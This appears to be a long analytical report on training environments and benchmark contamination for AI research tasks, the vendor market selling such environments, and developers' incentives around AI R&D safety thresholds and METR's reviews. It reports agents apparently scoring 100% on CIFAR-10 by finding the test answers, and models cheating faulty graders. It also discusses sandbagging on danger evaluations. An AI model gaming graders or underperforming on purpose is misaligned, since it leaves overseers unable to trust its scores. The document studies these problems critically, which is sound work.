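It probably did. Out of 39 runs on MLGym, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid result in 21 before training and 38 after. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the count rose from 29 to 38. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose in ten of the 14 cases where a model always submitted valid results both before and after training. The researchers also found that the untrained models often got stuck repeating the same useless edit, while the trained ones moved on to something else, which sounds like a more general improvement.

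The trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models scored 100% in every valid MLGym run on CIFAR-10. A classifier shouldn't reach 100% without access to the test answers, partly because some of the dataset's labels are wrong. The most likely explanation is that the agents found the answers.

They may have learned to do this in training. The paper prints only one training task in full. In that task, the starter program makes predictions for a public set of questions, and the file it downloads includes the answers. If other tasks have the same flaw, some of GPT-5's "successful" attempts may have copied the answers, and the smaller models would have learned to imitate them. A shared loophole also makes two environments close, and comparing their descriptions will not detect it.

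The gains on MLAgentBench and AutoResearch are better evidence of transfer, since those tests use different code and graders. The researchers conclude that familiarity with the interface isn't the only explanation. That seems right, but it is unknown how much of the MLGym gain comes from familiarity. Comparing the original and trained models on the same MLGym problems in a new harness would help to answer this.

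### Calibrating a threshold

A similarity cutoff such as 0.70 is useful only if training on tasks above it inflates test scores and training on tasks below it doesn't. Researchers have to measure whether this is true.

Training text can closely resemble a test without raising the score much. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material related to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Training on semantic duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy from 66% to about 86% on both halves, but training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates left it at 65–69%. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 52% of the Natural Questions test was contaminated and that this had almost no effect on the score.

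Singh and colleagues proposed choosing the threshold by its apparent effect:

estimated performance gain = score on the whole test − score on the items that count as clean

Suppose a threshold flags 20 of 100 questions, and a model gets 80% of those right and 50% of the rest. Its overall score is 56%, so the estimated gain is 6 points. The evaluator repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the one with the clearest gain.

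Comparing a model's scores on flagged and unflagged questions doesn't require training a model, but the score may be higher on the flagged questions just because they are easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data, which would create an apparent gain even if the duplicates had no effect. MLGym has only 13 tasks, far too few to divide this way.

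A training experiment would avoid both problems. Spiesberger and colleagues' design could be adapted for RL environments, which their study didn't cover. Researchers would take 40 Kaggle competitions that a model hadn't practised and set 20 aside. From the other 20, they would build three practice sets:

- the same problems with new descriptions and file names
- new problems with the same structure, as the road task is to the animal one
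- other Kaggle competitions with a different structure

They would train a separate copy of the model on each of the three sets, with the same number of tasks and updates, and a fourth copy on unrelated work as a control. All four copies would then attempt both halves of the 40 competitions and some new engineering work in another format.

excess gain = gain over the control on the competitions − gain over the control on the fresh work

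If a copy improves only on the 20 competitions behind its practice set, it has probably learned something specific to those problems. If it improves equally on all 40 competitions but not on the fresh work, it has learned the contest format or skills useful only in contests. Improvement on everything would suggest a broader skill. Comparing gains on the competitions with gains on the fresh work requires a common scale, since the fresh work may be harder.

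The researchers could then see which measure best predicts the excess gain. If the road-style tasks inflate scores as much as the reworded ones despite their much lower cosine similarity, a threshold on text similarity is the wrong safeguard and structure deserves more attention. If they don't, developers can worry less about tasks like SandMLE's.

Three training runs for each copy would make 12 runs. Not counting the tests, they would take about 4,200 GPU-hours if each run took 349, as World Model RL did for a 9-billion-parameter model. With ordinary GRPO, they would take about 14,000. The answer might not hold for much stronger models, because Singh and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from contamination. A developer would need to repeat at least part of the experiment on its own models.

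### What outsiders can measure

Most of these measures compare training tasks with a test, but the leading models' training tasks are private. The table separates the measures anyone can use from those that need the developer's help.

| Measure | Possible for outsiders | Needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences and embeddings | Comparing public training sets with public tests | Comparing private training tasks |
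| Structure, harness and grader | Comparing whatever documentation is public | Task files and settings |
| Provenance | Tracing public datasets | Records of what each private task came from |
| Changed format | Testing a finished model | Testing a copy from before the training |
| Calibration | Training open-weight models | Training the developer's own models |

Outsiders can also test whether a model recognises a benchmark's exact wording, as researchers did with GPT-4o on MLE-bench. But Singh and colleagues cite evidence that methods that don't search the training data detect contamination poorly.

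Changing the format is the most useful option for outsiders, because it needs only access to the finished model. Without the earlier copy, they can compare how much its score drops with how much other models' scores drop. A model whose score drops much more than the others has probably relied more on the familiar format, though it may also be weaker at whatever the new format requires.

The *ML-AutoResearch* paper came without links to its code or data, so outsiders can't check whether its training tasks used CIFAR-10 or IMDb. A list of the dataset names would be enough for them to check this.

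## Who builds and sells these environments?

Commercial training tasks are even harder for outsiders to check than academic ones, because most are sold under private contracts. Barber and Denain wrote the fullest public account of this market for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. They questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. The respondents are anonymous and half answered only in writing, so many of the figures are rough ranges that a few insiders agreed on.

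### Start-ups, labelling firms and in-house teams

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 start-ups that sell environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that these start-ups have any lasting advantage over one another.

Larger firms that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake, now sell environments too. Their main advantage is that they can put experts on a project faster than a developer could hire them. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), which argues for banning sales to China, reports an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market.

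Developers also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently begun building substantially more of them. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying.

According to Barber and Denain, a developer can use an environment to train a model by RL, to test a model, or to collect successful attempts for another model to imitate. One start-up employee estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. Developers behind the leaders tend to be more interested in imitation, which is easier to set up than large-scale RL.

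### Prices and spending

The table gives reported prices, including some from Huxiu for data that Chinese developers buy. The dollar equivalents assume seven yuan to the dollar.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed replica of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
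| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–$430) | Huxiu |
| Full record of a complex piece of work, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | Huxiu |

The Chinese prices date from November 2026 and the others from around the start of the year. They aren't directly comparable, because a record of someone's work still has to be turned into a task with a grader.

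Using a task often costs more than buying it. Mechanize, a start-up that builds programming environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL. A cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore waste more money than it saves. Computing costs are high partly because the most useful tasks are hard and need many attempts. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2–3% of the time. At 2.5%, a batch of 64 attempts has about an 80% chance of containing at least one success.

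The best-known figure for total spending comes from The Information, which wrote in September 2025 that people at Anthropic had talked about putting more than $1 billion into environments over the next year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate the compute to train on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. The report doesn't show how much Anthropic actually spent.

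Later figures make spending on that scale plausible. Zhou Yixiao's Chinese profile of Mercor, *揭秘Mercor* (2026), cites fundraising documents that put the company's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, so they paid Mercor roughly $560 million in six months, though that covers expert data of all kinds. Investors' valuation of another vendor, AfterQuery, rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

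### American vendors and Chinese developers

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the figure to two data entrepreneurs, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the $500 million covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for RL environments.

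There is reason for caution about the $500 million total. Mercor gets about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, and AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If Mercor earned about half of its first-half revenue in the second quarter, its Chinese sales would come to roughly $25 million a year. Together the two companies would account for only about 15% of the total, and other vendors would have to account for the rest. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. Both estimates are imprecise, and they may define the market differently.

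ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, followed in November with an investigation that linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers. EconoTimes says the evidence varies from company to company. The list doesn't establish that all nine sold RL environments. In the most specific finding, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

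The trade seems likely to grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year. Chinese suppliers are growing too. UniPat, a company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

### Who makes the machine learning research tasks?

Most known demand is for environments based on ordinary programming and office work, but some buyers want tasks closer to AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that Google DeepMind has been particularly interested in environments related to machine learning. Roko's Basilisk describes a list of what Tencent wanted to buy, which included training data for "self-improving AI systems". Neither account shows what the companies bought.

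Prime Intellect, which provides tools for training models, works more openly. It publishes environments on its Environments Hub and offers bounties to people who build them. Barber and Denain list AI research tasks among the bounties, such as nanoGPT speedrunning, where entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible.

Speedrunning suits RL well because every second saved can raise the reward, but it takes a lot of hardware. If each run takes three minutes on eight GPUs and an agent tries 50 changes per attempt, eight attempts would use 160 GPU-hours. That is not much less than the 192 GPU-hours needed for eight 24-hour attempts at an MLE-bench competition. Speedrunners also publish their winning code, so a model may score well by reproducing a known improvement instead of finding a new one.

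Barber and Denain don't mention paper replication in their account of the market. The clearest public example of paper-replication tasks is the set that Inherent built for its own model, Faraday. Commissioning the 242 training tasks at the usual prices would have cost about $48,000 to $484,000, but Inherent had language models blank out the figures and write the rubrics.

Developers have good reasons to build research tasks in-house, and Barber and Denain mention avoiding vendors' profit margins, keeping training priorities confidential, and having direct expertise in fields such as AI research. An AI company's staff may not know a bank's workflows, but they know how to diagnose a failed training run, and they presumably have records of past experiments that they could turn into tasks. Nobody has published an estimate of what share of research tasks developers build themselves. If the share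 is high, even a complete list of vendors' sales would miss much of the training most relevant to MLE-bench and PaperBench.

### Copying software to learn general skills

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, think developers need far more training tasks than anyone now makes. Their essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) compares RL today with language models before GPT-3, when researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each task. GPT-3 learned from such a broad collection of text that it could attempt many new tasks after seeing only a few examples. The founders expect RL across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt to new tasks in a similar way.

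Their estimate of the work required starts with DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. A training run with a thousand times as much RL compute would need about 6,000 years of tasks if it reused each task as often. Allowing for uncertainty, they settle on roughly 10,000 years.

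If the average task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years of continuous work would be about 11 million tasks. At current prices of $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion. Barnett and colleagues therefore want to make tasks from software that already exists.

In their method, called replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write a version that behaves exactly like the original. The first targets would be simple command-line tools, such as encryption tools, followed by websites, professional software and games. The environment grades each attempt by giving both programs the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

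This differs a lot from replicating a machine learning paper. Careful replications of an experiment may give somewhat different numbers, so they can't be checked for identical results the way correct copies of an encryption tool should be able to. PaperBench therefore needs thousands of rubric items and a language model to grade submissions against them. Copying software avoids that problem, but it doesn't involve choosing experiments or interpreting noisy results. It should help most with the parts of ML engineering that have a precise specification, such as reimplementing a data loader.

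Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering to write and that exact copying is unusual in everyday programming. They also doubt that the method would teach management or planning outside narrow software domains. But they argue that it would teach a model to read instructions closely, recover from mistakes and keep working through a long project. The coding model that Surge AI trained improved in similar ways.

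The evidence that breadth helps is mixed. In one experiment on Kaggle-style tasks, a model did better on new competitions when it was trained on nine tasks instead of three. But a Qwen3 model reached about the same medal rate whether it was trained on one collection of tasks or on another 43 times as large. All of those tasks were competitions or similar to them, so neither comparison tests the effect of training on thousands of very different environments. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted tasks to be similar enough to draw on common skills, which suggests that variety alone isn't enough.

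### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers it unlikely that replacing poor environments with good ones will cause a burst of progress. Those who expect one argue that developers have increased the computing they use for RL but wasted much of it on bad tasks, so better tasks could quickly push progress above its existing trend.

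Greenblatt's doubt is about the speed of progress, so it is compatible with Mechanize's claim that training on a broad range of environments produces general skill. Environments have presumably been improving for years, and the existing trend already reflects this. Progress would speed up only if environments started improving much faster than before.

The interviews give some reason to doubt that this can happen quickly, even with more money. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck". Finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Graders also need many revisions before models stop finding ways to cheat.

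A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that AI could change this by building the environments itself. Models can already generate many tasks. SandMLE produced 848 synthetic competitions, and GPT-5 helped produce 555 research tasks for MLGym's interface. But at least one of those 555 tasks gave agents access to the answers, so generated tasks still need checking.

Greenblatt estimates that RL on a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Another reader disputes this and suggests about 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000. Mechanize's figure of $2,400 falls within that higher range. If the higher estimate is right, developers already have a strong incentive to pay for good tasks, and these are probably scarce because they are hard to make.

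### Environments modelled on named benchmarks

Vendors and researchers openly build training environments that imitate tests. Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks, and MLE-Dojo copied the format of MLE-bench. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had started out much like SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, and were becoming more like an engineer's workplace.

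Outsiders can check public environments for overlap with a test, but it is harder to find out how closely private ones follow it. Huxiu reports that some Chinese data companies create leaderboards and also sell "same-source sprint packs", practice material drawn from the same source as the test, and that they reword questions to help customers score higher. This would be deliberate teaching to the test. Huxiu's evidence comes largely from industry insiders and doesn't establish that anyone sells such packs for MLE-bench or PaperBench.

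Buyers may also unintentionally encourage vendors to imitate tests. Huxiu describes developers training models with and without a vendor's data, then dropping vendors whose data doesn't help. If a developer measures the benefit on a public benchmark, data that resembles the benchmark will tend to look most valuable. How often this happens depends on which tests buyers use, which they rarely disclose.

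Standard technical requirements could also make environments more alike. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic makes vendors follow specific sandbox frameworks in most domains. This would make it easier to manage many suppliers. It could also give a model a lot of practice with one harness, which would inflate its scores on any test that used that harness.

### Selling both the practice and the test

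There is good evidence that some companies make both training environments and tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes experts working together to build "frontier evals and RL environments". Dagher describes an evaluation suite for which Mercor recruited 256 professionals, who spent five to ten days building simulated firms where agents could be "trained and tested".

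Prime Intellect does the same in public. Its Environments Hub also hosts evaluations, according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. In the talk *RL Environments at Scale*, Will Brown (2025), a researcher at the company, presents a reusable environment as a single basis for evaluation, synthetic data and training. This saves work and makes bugs easier to find, because more people run the same code.

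A model could learn the preferences of the experts who wrote both the practice and the test, even if the two share no tasks. Faraday raised a similar risk, because the same kind of judge scored both the training and the final test.

In September 2026, Mercor reported training a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,928 tasks. The model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. A gain that large on 480 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could depend partly on features the training tasks share with the benchmark. Testing the model on benchmarks from unrelated groups, as Surge AI did with its coding model, would help show how much of the gain depends on those features.

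### One set of tasks, several buyers

Vendors sell environments both exclusively and non-exclusively, and the price difference is a rough guide to how widely they expect to sell them. A vendor that charges four or five times as much for exclusive rights may be giving up about that many other sales. But a buyer may also pay extra to keep useful environments away from competitors.

EconoTimes cites Forbes as reporting that vendors can offer standardised datasets to several buyers, and ChinaTalk as reporting that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. These reports document the general practice but don't identify a set of ML engineering tasks that two developers both bought.

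When developers buy the same training tasks, test scores could misrepresent how their models compare with others. Suppose three equally capable models each score 50% on a test, and two of their developers then buy the same tasks, which raise those models' scores to 60%. The two buyers' models would still correctly appear tied, but the third would look worse even if the tasks had taught the others nothing beyond the test. Readers could also mistake the two gains for independent evidence of progress when both came from one vendor's tasks.

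Reuse can be contentious even without such effects. Alyona Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* describes rivals accusing Mercor of selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief denied that the company was helping to copy the two labs' models. The accusers included the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, both competitors of Mercor, so their accusation isn't strong evidence by itself.

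### Who knows what a developer bought?

The people who write the tasks often don't know whose model will use them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, describes Katya, a Mercor contractor who wrote chatbot questions and detailed criteria for grading the answers. Her managers called the buyer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for.

Vendors can't always keep their material secret. Mercor suffered a data breach that Huxiu puts at four terabytes, and Meta then suspended its work with the company. A breach at a vendor that stores both training tasks and unpublished test questions could expose both, though Huxiu's account doesn't establish that this happened at Mercor.

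Vendors don't always know how their customers use an environment. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much for collecting examples to imitate. A developer also keeps the files, so it can change how it uses a task years after buying it. A vendor may therefore not know whether a buyer trained on its tasks, tested on them or did both, even if the contract allowed it to say.

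## What do developers gain and lose from a high AI research score?

Developers that buy or build research tasks have mixed incentives to score high on AI research. A good score helps sell the model, and the skill behind it can speed up the developer's own work. But the leading developers' safety policies treat AI research ability as a danger beyond a certain level, and a developer whose model reaches that level takes on new duties and faces closer scrutiny.

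### What the score is worth

Developers market research ability as part of a broader ability to do hard technical work. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with examples of completed work, such as software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and a 30-hour formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Investors have reason to care about AI research in particular. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A reputation for research presumably also helps with hiring.

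A model with this skill is also useful inside the company that develops it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is some evidence that a developer could gain a lot from such a model, though more code isn't the same as more progress.

That gain depends on the model having real skill. A model that has only learned the routine of Kaggle competitions may impress customers for a while, but it won't find a better way to train its successor. A developer that relies on its own models for research therefore has good reason to measure their skill honestly, at least in private.

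### When research ability counts as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic can reach it in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

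- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

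Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains that a roughly fourfold rise in productivity doesn't double progress, because of diminishing returns. A simple formula shows why:

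speed-up in progress = (rise in productivity)^*a*

If *a* is 0.5, a fourfold rise in productivity doubles the pace of progress. If *a* is 0.3, the pace rises only about 1.5-fold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have their own thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's current wording with the 2025 versions of those two frameworks and gives examples of the tests each company has used.

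| Developer | Threshold for AI research ability | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replacing all its researchers and engineers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | CoBench, the AECI index and outside tests by METR, for Mythos 5.1 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | MLE-bench, PaperBench, SWE-bench Verified and tasks from OpenAI's own work, for GPT-5 |
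| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Substantially accelerating AI progress, or fully automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI | RE-Bench, for Gemini 3 Pro |

AECI is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists AECI alongside CoBench, an internal measure, and a description of how the model falls short of human researchers. In September, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

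None of these thresholds is a benchmark score. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Someone has to judge what a 70% medal rate or a steeper AECI trend means for the company's research, and incentives can influence that judgement.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold brings work and expense. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development for other AI systems to check for threats, and assess alignment regularly. It also plans to publish risk reports on the results, with at least one outside reviewer.

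But crossing the threshold need not stop development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. The change weakens the incentive to hide a dangerous result, because admitting one is now less likely to lead to a pause, but it also makes the threshold a weaker protection.

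### What each incentive predicts

If a developer cared only about sales, it would train its models for the tests that customers see, choose the settings that gave the highest scores and publish the best run. Its scores would rise more on those tests than on new ones.

A developer that cared only about avoiding safety duties would set up its model badly for the danger test, which wouldn't require changing the model itself. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate doubled when it could keep the best of eight attempts, and GPT-4o's varied more than tenfold between harnesses. The developer could therefore report a much lower score by allowing one attempt in a poor harness. Outsiders could detect this if they got far better results from the same model.

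A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checks for this separately and reported finding no instances in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1.

Developers also have good reason to stop relying on a test once models reach the top scores, because it can no longer be used to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. But the developer usually chooses the replacement, and its results may be easier to interpret in the developer's favour.

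These incentives can conflict. OpenAI's researchers proposed MLE-bench and PaperBench as measures for safety frameworks, but a high score on either is also good publicity. Training towards popular benchmarks will probably also raise Anthropic's AECI score, because the index is made of benchmarks. This makes it hard for a company to get high scores on the component benchmarks while keeping its index score low.

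An incentive is a reason to look for misconduct, but it doesn't show that any occurred. The documented cases are less clear-cut than the predictions, and the two best-known ones concern chat and ordinary programming rather than AI research.

### 27 private versions for Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place. The version in second place was an unreleased experimental one, tuned for conversation. When the downloadable version later entered the ranking, it placed 32nd.

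Meta had labelled the version of Llama 4 ranked on LMArena as experimental, and said that it tries out many custom variants. It also denied having trained Llama 4 on test sets. LMArena said that it had expected Meta to interpret LMArena's policy differently, and changed its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that Shivalika Singh and colleagues published later that month, argued that the problem went well beyond one model. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch and could choose which results to make public. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies at the top of the ranking.

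Choosing the best of many variants inflates a score even without extra training, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and luck gives each one's rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Popular models also collect more of the users' questions and votes. The paper estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions in the Arena's style, with a language model judging the answers. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with the 30% mixture and 49.9% with the 70% mixture. Scores on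 MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't improve.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a small automatic benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. It also argued that private testing was open to every developer and helped them find out which models people preferred. The first objection is fair, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on such data can greatly raise a score on similar questions. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Google trained their models for that purpose. The private variants are stronger evidence of what developers did, because Meta did submit them, though the rules allowed it.

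### OpenAI gives up a test it helped to build

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after engineers checked that each could be solved. Developers quoted their scores in nearly every product launch, and OpenAI also used the test in its safety evaluations. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

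OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests or descriptions. That is about 16% of the whole set. If no model could pass a faulty problem without having seen it before, a model that hadn't seen any of the problems could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already about 81%, so progress may have appeared to slow because models had few valid problems left to solve.

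The audit also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. This could happen without anyone deliberately training them for the test, since the problems come from public software projects and the fixes are on the web.

The published audit gives outsiders good reasons to accept OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified, whatever the company's motives, though a sceptic could point out that an Anthropic model held the best score at the time. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists SWE-bench Pro but not Verified, so at least one other developer has moved on.

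### After the research tasks ran out

Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its tests of AI research. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every task in the company's automated R&D suite, so the suite could not distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic put more weight on staff opinion and other evidence. Only one of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The others presumably disagreed partly because of the weaknesses the summary lists, such as difficulty handling ambiguous tasks and checking results.

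Eighteen people is such a small sample that, even if they were chosen at random, the true share of staff who agreed could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. They were also judging their own employer's tool, though they knew the work far better than an outsider would.

In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of an earlier survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

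That error made the model look slightly less dangerous, which fits the incentive to avoid safety duties, but a single miscounted answer could just as well be a slip. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the revised policy, describes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Outside testers depend on developers too. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including a questionnaire, an interview and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of nanoGPT speedrunning.

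When METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, the speedrun was one of its main reasons for calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Prime Intellect's bounties cover speedrunning environments, so a developer could easily train on this kind of task. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did, but a result on such a familiar contest needs support from newer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

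### Is progress twice as fast?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the company's pace of AI R&D rather than at a single model. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main finding is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

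Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR also based its conclusion partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

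Practising for benchmarks could distort such an estimate only if the amount of practice changed. Suppose true skill used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15. If practice inflates every score by the same 20 points, the inflation cancels out and the index still rises 1.5 times as fast as before. But if the inflation grows by 5 points in the latest year, the index rises by 20 points and the pace seems to have doubled.

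Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the figure of 1.4 may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The second explanation would count against the suspicion that Anthropic trains heavily for tests, but it is only a hypothesis.

METR's estimate also covers the kind of task that RL with automatic graders improves most. Progress on well-specified tasks could double while progress on choosing research questions lags, as it did in the open-ended projects whose papers human reviewers rejected. So the finding is strong evidence of faster progress on work that can be scored, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

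### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so METR's estimate put the company very close to it. Anthropic had also come close in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's private estimate was also just under 2, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

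METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that no current benchmark could reliably detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

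The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was also more reassuring than the private version, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have reason to prefer it. The published evidence can't establish whether that was the motive. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

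Zinner also traces how Anthropic's position changed in its filings for the share sale. On November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

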